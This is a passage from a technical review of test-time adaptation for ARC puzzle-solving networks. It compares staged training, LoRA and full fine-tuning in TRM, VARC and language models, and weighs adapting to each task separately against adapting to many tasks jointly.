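This argument fits an ARC task in one respect. Three demonstration pairs cover very few of the directions in which a new input can differ, and Kumar and colleagues point out that with so little data the problem can arise even for inputs of the same kind as the training examples. The argument fits less well in two other respects. TRM and VARC add their new part at the input instead of the output, so the calculation does not carry over directly. Also, Kumar and colleagues' proof that staging prevents the damage covers only perfect features,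 for which training the head alone would be enough. VARC solves only about one new task in six by training the embedding alone, so its trunk is far from perfect in this sense.

### What later theory adds

Later work supports the observation that staging limits changes to the features. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that in language models, too, staging changed the features less than full fine-tuning and gave better results. The head's weights grew a lot while it trained alone. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the length of the first stage controls how much the features change. In a two-layer linear model, the longer the head trains alone, the less the features change afterwards. A longer first stage is not always better, because although large changes can distort the features and hurt performance, some change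 is necessary when a task needs new features.

The size of the new part's starting values matters as well. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simple linear network that receives new output weights of size γ before fine-tuning. Among all the solutions that fit the new data, training selects the one with the lowest total cost. Giving a feature a small weight z costs about z²/(2s), with

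s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

Here β is the feature's weight after pre-training, while c and λ describe the network's original starting values. With c = 0.1 and λ = 0, s is 2.21 + γ² for a feature with β = 1 and 0.4 + γ² for one that pre-training did not use. If γ is 0, the penalty for using the pre-trained feature is 5.5 times smaller, so training is strongly biased toward using it. If γ is 3, the penalty is only 1.2 times smaller, and the benefit of pre-training almost disappears.

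This may partly explain why TRM adapted better from the average embedding than from random values, since averaging many different vectors produces a shorter one. The comparison is only an analogy, because the new weights in Anguita and colleagues' work are in the output layer.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to staging. It considers a task that requires m features the network already has and one that it lacks. While the head trains alone, it gives the old features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. When the rest of the network unfreezes, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them, so staging only delays the distortion of those features.

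Their alternative is to train all the layers together but give the head a much higher learning rate, so that it readjusts almost immediately whenever the features change. In the limiting case they analyse, the old features stay fixed while the missing one develops. For inputs with d numbers, the network then needs a number of examples proportional to d, regardless of how many features it already has, whereas learning all m features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d.

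Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with 20 known features, inputs of 500 numbers and 4,000 examples. Every method that could change the features reached almost zero training loss, but their performance on new data differed. Staging distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did, and its test performance got worse after a good start. Using separate learning rates and penalizing movement of the feature layer away from its pre-trained weights both caused almost no distortion and gave much better test results, but took considerably more passes through the data.

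Their setting is closer to ARC than a setting with perfect features is, because an ARC task may need an operation that the trunk lacks. TRM's training already appears consistent with their advice, since its embeddings have a learning rate 100 times that of its trunk. If so, full fine-tuning would provide much of the benefit of staging, which could explain the tie McGovern found.

The actual difference in speed is much smaller than 100-fold, though, because each embedding appeared in at most about one step in 300 in McGovern's simulation. Over 300 steps, each number in an embedding could move by about 0.02, while each trunk parameter could move by up to 0.06, although the trunk's updates may partly cancel.

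VARC's staged schedule departs further from this advice. The trunk keeps changing in the second stage, but the frozen embedding cannot readjust. A simple alternative to test would be giving VARC's embeddings a higher learning rate from the start.

### Full fine-tuning without a task embedding

A network that reads the demonstration pairs as part of its input has no untrained embedding, so its trunk receives useful information from the first step. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, the developer N8Programs reports results for such a network, a 50-million-parameter transformer. Before adaptation, it scored 9.0% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with a single answer. After full fine-tuning at test time and a vote over 128 candidates, it scored 47.75% with two answers allowed. Pooling the candidates of three separately adapted copies raised this to 51.50%.

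Adaptation accounts for only part of the increase from 9.0% to 47.75%, because voting and the second answer also help. They raised VARC's score by a factor of about one and a half. If they helped the unadapted transformer by the same factor, it would score around 14%, and adaptation would account for the remaining 34 points or so. This estimate is rough because an unadapted network may benefit more or less from voting.

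Before adaptation, more pre-training and a larger network made much less difference. The 50-million-parameter network scored 5.125% after 1.13 billion training tokens, 9.0% after 3.0 billion and 8.5% after 3.4 billion. A 440-million-parameter version scored 9.25% after 0.8 billion tokens. N8Programs also trained a separate classifier to recognise correct answers, but it did not improve the vote.

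The scoring here is slightly more lenient than that of Deliège and colleagues. Some scores include half a task (5.125% of 400 tasks is 20.5), so a task with several test inputs can receive partial credit. This matters little on ARC-AGI-1, where Deliège and colleagues found that scoring each test input separately raised VARC's results by 0.3 points.

VARC scores 54.5%, above the transformer's 47.75%, although it has about a third as many parameters and starts each task with a random embedding. The two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the embedding's effect, but full fine-tuning can evidently work well when the embedding starts out random.

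## Low-rank updates in small networks and in language models

Developers often adapt a large language model by training only a small correction to its weights, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes each weight matrix along a few directions. LoRA is a compromise between freezing the trunk and training all of it. It works well for language models on ARC, but when McGovern tried it on TRM, it did hardly better than training the embeddings alone.

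### The low-rank correction

Most of a transformer's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA keeps W frozen and adds a trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is an m × n matrix, A is r × n, and B is m × r. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually much smaller than m and n, and the constant α, which scales the correction. A reduces the input to r weighted sums, and B turns those sums into a change in the output. However long training lasts, the correction can respond to at most r directions of the input and change the output along at most r directions.

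How much this matters depends on the change a task needs. Suppose a network represents each colour by a unit vector perpendicular to the others, and one of its matrices copies colours unchanged. Let u and v be the vectors for colours 2 and 7. Adding −(u − v)(u − v)ᵀ to the matrix makes it swap these two colours and leave the others alone. This correction has rank 1. Rearranging all nine non-black colours needs a correction of rank 8 at most. Replacing the copying with an unrelated operation could need a correction whose rank equals the number of rows in the matrix.

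Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the network at first computes exactly what it did before. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so the first step changes only B. Changes to A start to matter as B grows.

An adapter, as the pair A and B is called, has r(m + n) trainable numbers. TRM's vectors have 512 numbers, while 4,096 is a common width for language models with about 8 billion parameters. For square matrices of these two sizes, the counts are:

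| | 512 × 512 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the matrix | 262,144 | 16,777,216 |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 16,384 (6.25%) | 131,072 (0.78%) |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 32,768 (12.5%) | 262,144 (1.56%) |
| Adapter of rank 256 | 262,144 (100%) | 2,097,152 (12.5%) |

A rank-r adapter for a d × d matrix has 2r/d times as many parameters as the matrix, so at the same rank this ratio is eight times as large for a matrix one-eighth as wide. At rank 256, which some ARC systems use, an adapter for a 512 × 512 matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself, but the update it produces can have at most half the matrix's maximum rank.

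### What the saving is worth in a small trunk

Low-rank updates mainly save memory. Adam stores four numbers for each parameter it trains: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, training all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 gigabytes, and an L4 GPU has 24 gigabytes. With rank-16 adapters, the trained part takes about 1 gigabyte and the frozen weights, stored at two bytes each, take another 16, so the model just about fits. Training all 7 million of TRM's trunk parameters takes only 112 megabytes.

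In TRM, the trunk also has fewer parameters to train than the new task embeddings. The 120 tasks in McGovern's simulation require 61.5 million new embedding parameters, and full fine-tuning adds the trunk's 7 million, for a total of 68.5 million. Rank-16 adapters would add about 0.4 million instead of 7 million, reducing the total by only about a tenth.

LoRA also saves some computation, but less in a narrow network. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 3N² multiplications per input vector for an N × N matrix in full fine-tuning, and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA at rank r. At rank 16, LoRA therefore takes 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning at width 4,096, and 73% at TRM's width of 512. The saving disappears when r reaches N/6, which is about 85 in TRM. At rank 128, TRM's training steps would take about 17% more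 computation with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

That leaves regularisation as a reason to use LoRA in TRM. McGovern hoped that training fewer parameters would reduce overfitting, but also suspected that a network this small might need to update all its parameters to adapt.

### McGovern's result

McGovern tested LoRA in the same simulation as the other methods, training the new task embeddings together with adapters on the trunk's linear layers. Accuracy stayed low, far below that of full fine-tuning. LoRA scored slightly below embedding-only tuning at pass@2 and slightly above it at pass@1000, which allows a thousand candidate answers.

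McGovern considers pass@1000 less noisy than pass@2. When both methods solve almost nothing at pass@2, one task can reverse their order, so the scores aren't evidence that adding the adapters did harm. The scores do show that the adapters added very little, even though they could change the trunk, which embedding-only tuning leaves fixed.

McGovern takes this as a sign that LoRA limits TRM's ability to adapt. That conclusion is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the rank, α, or the adapters' learning rate. According to the paper, the adaptation runs kept the pre-training settings apart from a few listed changes, so the adapters probably trained at the trunk's rate of 0.0002, which McGovern had set for full matrices.

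### LoRA against full fine-tuning

To measure how much the learning rate matters, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models on an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, using full fine-tuning and LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512. It tried a range of learning rates for each condition and compared the best results, so that a badly chosen rate would not skew the comparison. It measured loss instead of benchmark scores, which are noisier.

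At high ranks, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in full fine-tuning. With a billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did somewhat better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and somewhat worse on the other. At lower ranks, the loss followed the same curve at first and then fell more slowly. The higher the rank, the later this slowdown began. Thinking Machines attributes it to the adapter's limited capacity to store information, which slows learning once the adapter is full.

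LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning to do this well. A fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and preliminary results suggested a factor of 15 for runs of up to about 100 steps. The best rate for LoRA varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Thinking Machines has no adequate explanation for the factor of ten. Its theoretical estimate of the ratio is the model's width divided by 2α, which would give 8 for a network as wide as TRM with α = 32. The estimate failed for the language models, where the ratio stayed near ten at every width.

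If the rule holds for TRM, McGovern's adapters needed a learning rate of about 0.002 but were trained at a tenth of that. The low rate could explain some of the poor result, though perhaps not all of it. In Thinking Machines' analysis, the number of steps A needs to change substantially is its initial size divided by the learning rate. With the usual starting values of about 1/√512 = 0.044, that is about 220 steps at McGovern's rate. The simulation ran for 6,000 steps, so the low rate would have slowed the adapters' training without stopping it.

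The batch size may also have been unfavourable to LoRA. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. With batches of 32, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training. McGovern used batches of 384 and found that smaller ones did not help, but does not say whether any of the smaller-batch runs used LoRA.

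McGovern's comparison therefore shows that LoRA did not work in TRM with these settings. It can't show that the low rank was the reason, or that better settings would have failed too. Testing four learning rates at each of three ranks would take 12 runs of 6,000 steps, or less than three days on the competition's four GPUs.

Thinking Machines cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues as evidence that even a well-tuned LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets, where training resembles pre-training. An ARC task has far less data, with only three pairs and their variants.

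### Language models that adapt to ARC with LoRA

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a separate adapter for each puzzle. They first fine-tuned all the weights of Llama models on ARC-like puzzles, some from RE-ARC and some from 6,426 puzzle generators written by GPT-4 models. At test time, they put all but one of a puzzle's demonstration pairs in the prompt and trained the model to predict the output of the remaining pair. Leaving out each pair in turn, changing the order of the pairs and adding variants produced up to 250 training examples per puzzle. They trained each rank-128 adapter for at most about 250 optimiser steps. They tuned the learning rate, choosing 0.00005 for the smaller models and 0.0001 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

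This procedure raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The increase includes the effect of voting over variants. Another team's fine-tuned model of the same size scored 53.0% with this procedure and 39.3% with that team's own test-time training.

The paper's largest relative gain, about sixfold, came from a billion-parameter model on a sample of 80 tasks. The paper reports a rise from 5% to 29%, but these numbers appear to be counts of solved tasks, because it also describes a loss of 11 tasks as a 38% drop, and 11 is 38% of 29. If so, the model solved 6% of the sample before adaptation and 36% afterwards. The baseline model had already been fine-tuned on ARC-like puzzles and lacked only the test-time adaptation.

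Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, used LoRA in both stages. They cut the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter language model from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, then trained rank-256 adapters on RE-ARC data for 98 GPU-hours. For each test puzzle, they trained rank-32 adapters for 64 steps, one example at a time, which took 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card. They report that changing the training settings made only a marginal difference.

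Their results separate test-time training from the methods used to choose an answer:

| Stage added | Llama, 3 billion parameters (%) | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| Test-time training | 40.9 | 44.5 |
| One answer from each of 16 variants | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Scoring every answer under 16 variants | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Systematic search for probable answers | 61.4 | 71.6 |

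Test-time training raised both models' scores by 26 points. The last three stages added another 20 to 27 points without further training. In the scoring stage, the program multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to an answer under different rotations and recolourings, so a low probability under any one of them lowers the answer's rank.

A similar design won the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2. According to NVIDIA, its researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget scored 24.03% under the name NVARC with a 4-billion-parameter model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the version NVARC later released. Its developers fully fine-tuned it on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. For each test puzzle, the program creates a fresh adapter of rank 256 for the attention and feed-forward matrices and the embedding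 and output layers, then trains it once on each of 128 variants. In four runs on the semi-private tasks, the model averaged 28.96%.

Nguyen and Trinh also give some idea of what the adapters contribute. The score was 10.42% without test-time training, but that run also replaced the usual search with a larger model choosing among sampled answers, so the difference can't be attributed to the adapters alone. On 30 synthetic puzzles, where only test-time training differed, the model solved two without it and six with it.

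One of their runs is relevant to McGovern's learning rate. When they trained the adapters at a fifth of the usual rate, the score was 25.69%, about 3 points below the average. This was only one run, and repeated runs of the same configuration vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. But it suggests that LoRA can still work when the learning rate is several times too low, at least in a model that already solves some puzzles.

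Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues also adapt their ARC-AGI-2 model with LoRA adapters. High scores with LoRA show that it is good enough for these models, but testing whether it is as good as full fine-tuning would require a run that trains all the weights on the same puzzles.

### Does the size of the network explain the difference?

Among language models, size seems to matter little. Franzen and colleagues found almost the same gain from test-time training in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Akyürek and colleagues found that models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached the same final score. *Tina* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA and reinforcement learning was competitive with other reasoning models built on the same base.

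All of these are more than a hundred times larger than TRM's trunk. Ingram and Merritt's transformer is closer in size, at about a quarter of TRM's, and it learned many tasks with low-rank adapters. LoRA can therefore work in a very small network, although these tasks had familiar rules and 400 examples each instead of three.

### How much the network still has to learn

A language model has an ARC puzzle's demonstration pairs in its prompt, so after fine-tuning on similar puzzles it can solve some puzzles before any adaptation. The adapter then only has to improve a guess. TRM starts with no information about the puzzle's rule, and tuning the embedding alone left its score near zero, so the trunk probably has to learn something new. If that requires changing the weights in many directions, a low-rank update will limit TRM more than it limits a language model.

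Ingram and Merritt's results fit this explanation, since the same adapters worked much worse on the tasks their network had performed worst on beforehand. The low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning in language models also fits. However, difficult tasks could be harder to learn with any method, and Ingram and Merritt did not repeat the runs with full fine-tuning.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested their method outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. With ten examples per task and adapters of rank 64, the method reached an average accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 50.5% for putting the examples in the prompt. The gains were largest on tasks with clear structural patterns, such as matching brackets. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions, which takes several steps of calculation. They suggest that this kind of training helps a model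 more with picking up patterns than with step-by-step computation, but they leave the question open. The result does not show that a higher rank would have prevented the drop.

Language-model agents provide another case in which little new learning may be needed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, update an adapter while an agent works on a task, training it every five steps on text from the current attempt. They conclude that this mainly keeps the agent from repeating itself and does not teach it new abilities. With a 27-billion-parameter model on 140 simulated household tasks, they compared four ranks:

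| Rank | Change from the baseline (percentage points) | Equivalent number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.7 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −1.4 | −2 |
| 32 | −4.3 | −6 |

Wang and colleagues describe ranks 4 to 16 as stable and rank 32 as modestly worse, but even that drop could be chance. If the runs at ranks 8 and 32 had different outcomes on 14 tasks, for example, two equally good settings would split those tasks 10 to 4 or wider 18% of the time. The baseline is also ambiguous, since it could be the rank-8 run or the agent without adaptation. If it is the agent without adaptation, then adaptation did not improve this model's score at any of the four ranks, and the table would be weak evidence about which rank learns best.

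NVARC is harder to fit into this explanation because its adapters work on ARC-AGI-2, where LoRA failed in TRM. One possible reason is that NVARC was pre-trained on more than 100,000 puzzles, so a new rule may have required less new computation than it did for a network trained on ARC-AGI-1. Its adapters also serve one puzzle at a time, whereas McGovern's served all 120 tasks at once.

### Whether an adapter can hold the data

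Thinking Machines compares the size of an adapter with the amount of information in the training data. Earlier work estimated that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so at that rate it could store about 6 million bits.

In an ARC task, a cell with ten possible colours holds at most log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so three output grids of 30 by 30 cells hold at most about 9,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter could store more than 600 times that amount. Storage capacity therefore cannot be the reason ARC systems use ranks of 32 to 256, although a higher rank may still make a solution easier to find.

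In TRM the margin is much smaller, because one set of adapters has to serve 120 tasks. These have about three pairs each, and Nguyen and Trinh give a median of 361 cells per input grid, with outputs typically the same size. That makes at most roughly 430,000 bits. If all the trunk's matrices were 512 by 512, the adapters could hold:

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
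| 4 | 109,000 | 219,000 bits |
| 8 | 219,000 | 438,000 bits |
| 16 | 438,000 | 875,000 bits |

By this estimate, rank 16 would be more than enough, but rank 4 might be too low. The true requirement is probably lower, since many output cells repeat the input and the embeddings also store some of the information. However, TRM may learn variants of the same task as if they were unrelated. Memorising all 1,001 versions separately would take some 430 million bits, about 30 times what the whole trunk could hold. Full fine-tuning would then exceed the trunk's capacity too, so limited capacity would not explain why it did so much better than LoRA.

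In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapters with too little capacity kept up with full fine-tuning at first and fell behind later. If TRM's adapters were behind within the first few hundred steps, low capacity would be an unlikely cause, and the learning rate or batch size would be more plausible.

### Why regularisation may not have helped

TRM overfits heavily, so limiting how far the trunk can change could have improved its answers on new inputs. McGovern's result shows no such improvement, probably because LoRA restricted the wrong part of the network. Both methods left the 61.5 million embedding parameters free to change.

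Restricting the trunk may even encourage overfitting. If the adapters learn slowly, the embeddings do more of the adapting, and each one can fit its own variant's few pairs without finding a rule that covers the other variants. Language models with one adapter per puzzle don't have this problem, because the adapter has to fit all the variants.

A test that takes little compute could show whether low rank is the obstacle. An experimenter would subtract a TRM's pre-trained weights from its weights after full fine-tuning, then use the singular value decomposition to find the closest rank-16 approximation of each difference. If the network still solved its new tasks with these approximations added to the pre-trained weights and with its trained embeddings, then a good rank-16 adapter exists and McGovern's training failed to find it. A large drop in performance would suggest that full fine-tuning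 relies on higher-rank updates, though LoRA might still reach a different, low-rank solution.

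## Adapting to one task at a time or to many together

VARC adapts a separate, temporary copy of the network to each new task, while McGovern adapts one copy of TRM to all the new tasks together. Results differ across studies on which approach works better.

### What each could gain

In joint adaptation, every update for one task also changes the trunk for the others. Let g_A and g_B be the trunk's gradients for tasks A and B. A small step of size η on task B changes the loss on task A by about

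−η g_A · g_B

If the gradients for A and B point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on B helps with A. If they point in opposing directions, training on B makes performance on A worse, which researchers call interference.

In an invented example, one parameter in the trunk controls how well it separates coloured cells from the background, and another controls whether it moves them down or up. Task A is the gravity puzzle, where the coloured cells fall, and in task B they rise. At first the gradients for A and B are (3, 1) and (3, −2). Their dot product is 7, so a step of size 0.1 on B lowers A's loss by about 0.7. Once the trunk can separate cells from background, the gradients are (0, 1) and (0, −2), and the same step raises A's loss by about 0.2. Task embeddings can reduce this conflict, but only once the trunk responds differently to each task's embedding.

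Adapting a separate copy of the network to each task avoids interference between tasks and lets each copy specialise completely, but no copy learns from the other new tasks.

Joint adaptation does not seem to reduce the compute per presentation by much. In the TRM runs of Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, joint pre-training took 1.0 to 1.6 GPU-hours per million presentations, and the longer per-task adaptation took about 1.2 to 1.3, assuming three pairs per task. Joint adaptation can therefore save a lot of compute only if training on one task also helps with others, so that fewer presentations are needed.

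Joint adaptation also requires all the tasks to be available at once. The ARC Prize competition supplies them together, but Hu and colleagues point out that this cannot be assumed in general. Vakde accepts the objection and no longer quotes a cost per task, since one 67-cent run covered every puzzle. If 400 puzzles arrived one by one and each needed a new run of similar length, they would cost about $268 in total.

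### One puzzle and nothing else

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, the limiting case of per-task training. For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a new, randomly initialized network of only 76,000 parameters for 2,000 steps on that puzzle alone.

The method treats solving a puzzle as compressing it. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the inputs and the missing answer. Apart from some reweighting, training minimises

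KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy of the known grids

where μ and Σ are the learned mean and variance of z. The first term measures how much information z carries about the puzzle, and the second how much more it would take to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. A number in z costs nothing if it keeps a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but about 5.5 bits if it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Storing every grid cell by cell is therefore expensive, while a rule shared by all the pairs takes up space only once. The missing answer is not part of the loss, so the hope is that the rule that compresses the known grids also fills it in correctly.

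Liao and Gu leave the network's weights out of this count, a choice they call "somewhat reckless". They also put a lot of knowledge about ARC into the architecture. The network treats all colours, orientations and pair orders alike unless z specifies a difference, so it needs no task variants. Some layers perform operations useful for ARC, such as shifting a grid by one cell. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design these layers, but the network never trains on those puzzles.

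CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. More steps would probably not have helped much, since it had already reached 19.25% after 1,000 steps and 21.50% after 1,500. It cannot count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times, and Liao and Gu believe its abilities come from specific layers.

A U-Net, a standard image-processing network, scored only 0.75% when trained on one puzzle at a time. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the U-Net automatically failed any puzzle whose input and output differed in size. VARC also scored 26.4% without pre-training, which shows that a fairly ordinary transformer can do well on single puzzles if it has a suitable canvas and task variants.

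### What other tasks add without pre-training

Networks that start from random weights score much higher when they train on many tasks together. These are pass@2 scores on ARC-AGI-1, in per cent:

| Network | Each test task alone | All test tasks, no others | Test tasks and other tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | 20 | – | 44 |
| TRM | 19.63 | – | 44.6 |
| HRM | – | 31 | 41 |

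Both TRM scores come from training with about 100,000 presentations per pair, so shorter training alone does not explain the 25-point gap. However, the joint runs of TRM and Vakde's transformer also included the public training tasks, which could have been used for pre-training. Their advantage therefore combines what the network learned from those tasks with what it learned from other test tasks.

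Adding tasks from outside the test set to HRM's training raised its score by 10 points. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about 21% if it were trained on each test task separately. If so, training on all the test tasks together would add about another 10 points.

Joint training does not guarantee a high score. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on the same hundreds of tasks as HRM, and it only matched Liao and Gu's CompressARC, which relies on a carefully designed architecture instead.

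Liao and Gu also propose a joint version of CompressARC in which all puzzles share one set of weights, and each has its own low-rank correction or an embedding that determines its weights. They expect this to produce more correct answers, but they did not test it because running all the puzzles in parallel would have slowed their research.

### When the network is already pre-trained

Hu and colleagues found that a pre-trained VARC scored about 10 points higher when adapted to each task separately than when adapted to many together. That difference amounts to about 40 tasks, far more than the variation between runs.

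Their explanation, that joint training makes the network forget its pre-training, is plausible given the amount of training. If the joint run used VARC's usual 15,300 presentations for each of the 400 tasks, the trunk processed 6.1 million presentations. That is about 15% as many as in pre-training, and none came from the pre-training tasks.

Per-task adaptation can also disturb what the network has learned. Deliège and colleagues saw this in VARC's new embeddings, but the trunk may still be able to solve the old tasks. Researchers could test forgetting directly by running the adapted trunk on some training tasks with their original embeddings and counting how many it still solves.

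Interference among the new tasks could also explain VARC's result, since one trunk would have to handle 400 tasks in 51 versions each. If the cause is forgetting, the network's score should rise at first and then fall, and mixing old tasks into the training should help. If the cause is interference, joint adaptation could lag behind per-task adaptation from early on, and mixing in old tasks would help little.

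McGovern reports that TRM can reach similar performance whether it trains on one task at a time or on many together, but that joint training takes less compute. McGovern compared training networks of the same size on one, eight and 120 tasks. Splitting an adaptation run into separate batches of tasks took longer and did not materially improve the score.

McGovern's result may not contradict the VARC result. VARC's score fell by nearly a fifth in joint adaptation. The same relative drop from TRM's 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2 would be only one or two of the 120 tasks, which McGovern could easily have missed. TRM also had less chance to forget, because its joint adaptation in the competition used less than 1% as many presentations as its pre-training.

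Akyürek and colleagues compared training a separate adapter for each task with training one adapter shared across all tasks, using a billion-parameter language model. On 80 ARC tasks, the shared adapter solved seven fewer. If the two approaches differed on only those seven tasks, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 1.6% of the time. If the shared adapter instead failed 12 tasks that the separate adapters solved and solved 5 that they failed, the figure would be 14%.

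On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly verbal tasks, the shared adapter did better than separate adapters for each task when tested with an 8-billion-parameter model. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that ARC puzzles are hard to tell apart because they all have the same format, so their gradients may conflict. The verbal tasks come with different instructions, and training on some helps with others. For example, training on logic puzzles with five objects helps with three-object puzzles without harming word sorting.

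Difficulty in telling tasks apart is a less convincing explanation for VARC, which has a separate embedding for every task variant.

### Dividing the time between joint and per-task training

An adaptation run can also combine the two methods. *How to Train Your HRM* studies a schedule with three stages: pre-training, joint fine-tuning at test time, and finally "overfitting", which trains a specialised model for each task. The best fine-tuning data included both the training and the evaluation tasks. Results were also best when fine-tuning received most of the test-time compute, typically at least twice as much as the per-task stage.

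In the ARC Prize competition, a two-to-one split of the twelve hours would leave four hours on four L4 GPUs for the per-task stage. With 240 tasks, that is four minutes per task on one GPU. VARC's usual adaptation takes 70 seconds on an H100, or more than nine minutes on an L4 if the L4 runs at an eighth of the speed. The per-task stage would therefore have to take less than half as long as VARC's, before allowing time to produce the answers.

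Including the old training tasks in the joint stage may help prevent forgetting, since the network keeps training on them. McGovern mixed no old tasks into TRM's adaptation, so that run lacked this protection. Including the old tasks could also explain why the early gains from pre-training "may not persist", because a network without pre-training would learn from the same tasks during fine-tuning and could gradually catch up.

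### Does pre-training decide which is better?

One way to reconcile these results is that joint training supplies the knowledge tasks share, but causes interference if pre-training has already supplied it. This happens in the two-number example, where training on B helps with A only until the trunk has learned the skill the two tasks share.

| Result | Start | What worked better | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
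| Vakde's transformer | Random | Joint | Yes |
| TRM without pre-training | Random | Joint | Yes |
| VARC | Pre-trained on ARC | Per-task | Yes |
| Language model on ARC | Fine-tuned on ARC-like puzzles | Per-task | Yes |
| McGovern's TRM | Pre-trained on ARC | Similar scores, joint cheaper | Not clearly |
| *How to Train Your HRM* | Pre-trained on ARC | Mostly joint, then per-task | Partly |
| Language model on BIG-Bench Hard | Pre-trained on general text | Joint | Not clearly |

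The agreement in the first two rows is weaker than it looks, because those joint runs included the training tasks. The runs show that a network needs knowledge from other tasks, but pre-training could also have supplied that knowledge.

McGovern's result fits the hypothesis only if pre-training left TRM with a lot of shared knowledge still to learn, or if the scores were too noisy to reveal interference. The language model on BIG-Bench Hard already answered half the questions correctly from examples in its prompt, so it hardly lacked relevant knowledge. If shared knowledge is defined loosely enough to include practice on these particular tasks, the hypothesis could explain almost any result. Akyürek and colleagues explain this case better by arguing that the outcome depends on how similar and how distinguishable the tasks are. Pre-training is therefore probably one of several factors.

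A decisive experiment would compare joint and per-task adaptation in the same network, starting once from random weights and once from pre-trained ones. Every run would use the same test tasks and the same number of presentations per task. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck have done the per-task half for both TRM and VARC. At their smaller budget, each missing joint run would take only about 6 to 15 GPU-hours if it ran at the speed of their pre-training.

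If the hypothesis is right, joint adaptation should do better than adapting to one task at a time when both start from random weights, and worse when both start from pre-trained ones. If the same method does better from both starting points, pre-training does not determine which method is better, at least for that network and budget. If joint adaptation does worse from the pre-trained weights, repeating that run with old training tasks mixed in would help show whether the cause was forgetting or interference between the new tasks.

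## How far adaptation reaches from a narrow set of training tasks

An ARC network trains on a few hundred or a few thousand puzzles before it adapts to a new one. It may carry over the rules of those puzzles, or only general skills such as reading a grid and copying colours. If it carries over rules, adaptation should work mainly on tasks close to the training tasks, whereas general skills could also help on tasks that are less similar.

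### What the other tasks contribute

HRM's score fell only from 41 to 31 points when ARC Prize retrained it on the 400 evaluation tasks alone. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time", meaning that gradient descent on a task's demonstration pairs encodes a program for that task in the weights.

The missing 10 points are evidence against a strong version of this reading, in which other tasks contribute nothing. They amount to about 40 tasks, or three standard errors.

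Networks that adapt to one task at a time give a cleaner test, because the test tasks cannot help one another. The table compares pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1 with and without training on other tasks. For TRM and for VARC without RE-ARC, it uses the best scores that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck obtained:

| Network | Without the other tasks (%) | With them (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, all test tasks together | 31 | 41 | 76% |
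| TRM, one test task at a time | 19.63 | 37.50 | 52% |
| VARC, one at a time, no RE-ARC | 35.50 | 40.00 | 89% |
| VARC, one at a time, with RE-ARC | 26.4 | 54.5 | 48% |

The foundation's interpretation fits VARC without RE-ARC well, if VARC can adapt for a long time. It does not fit TRM, because TRM loses nearly half its score without pre-training. It also does not fit VARC with RE-ARC data and its usual short adaptation.

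### Sixteen tasks already help

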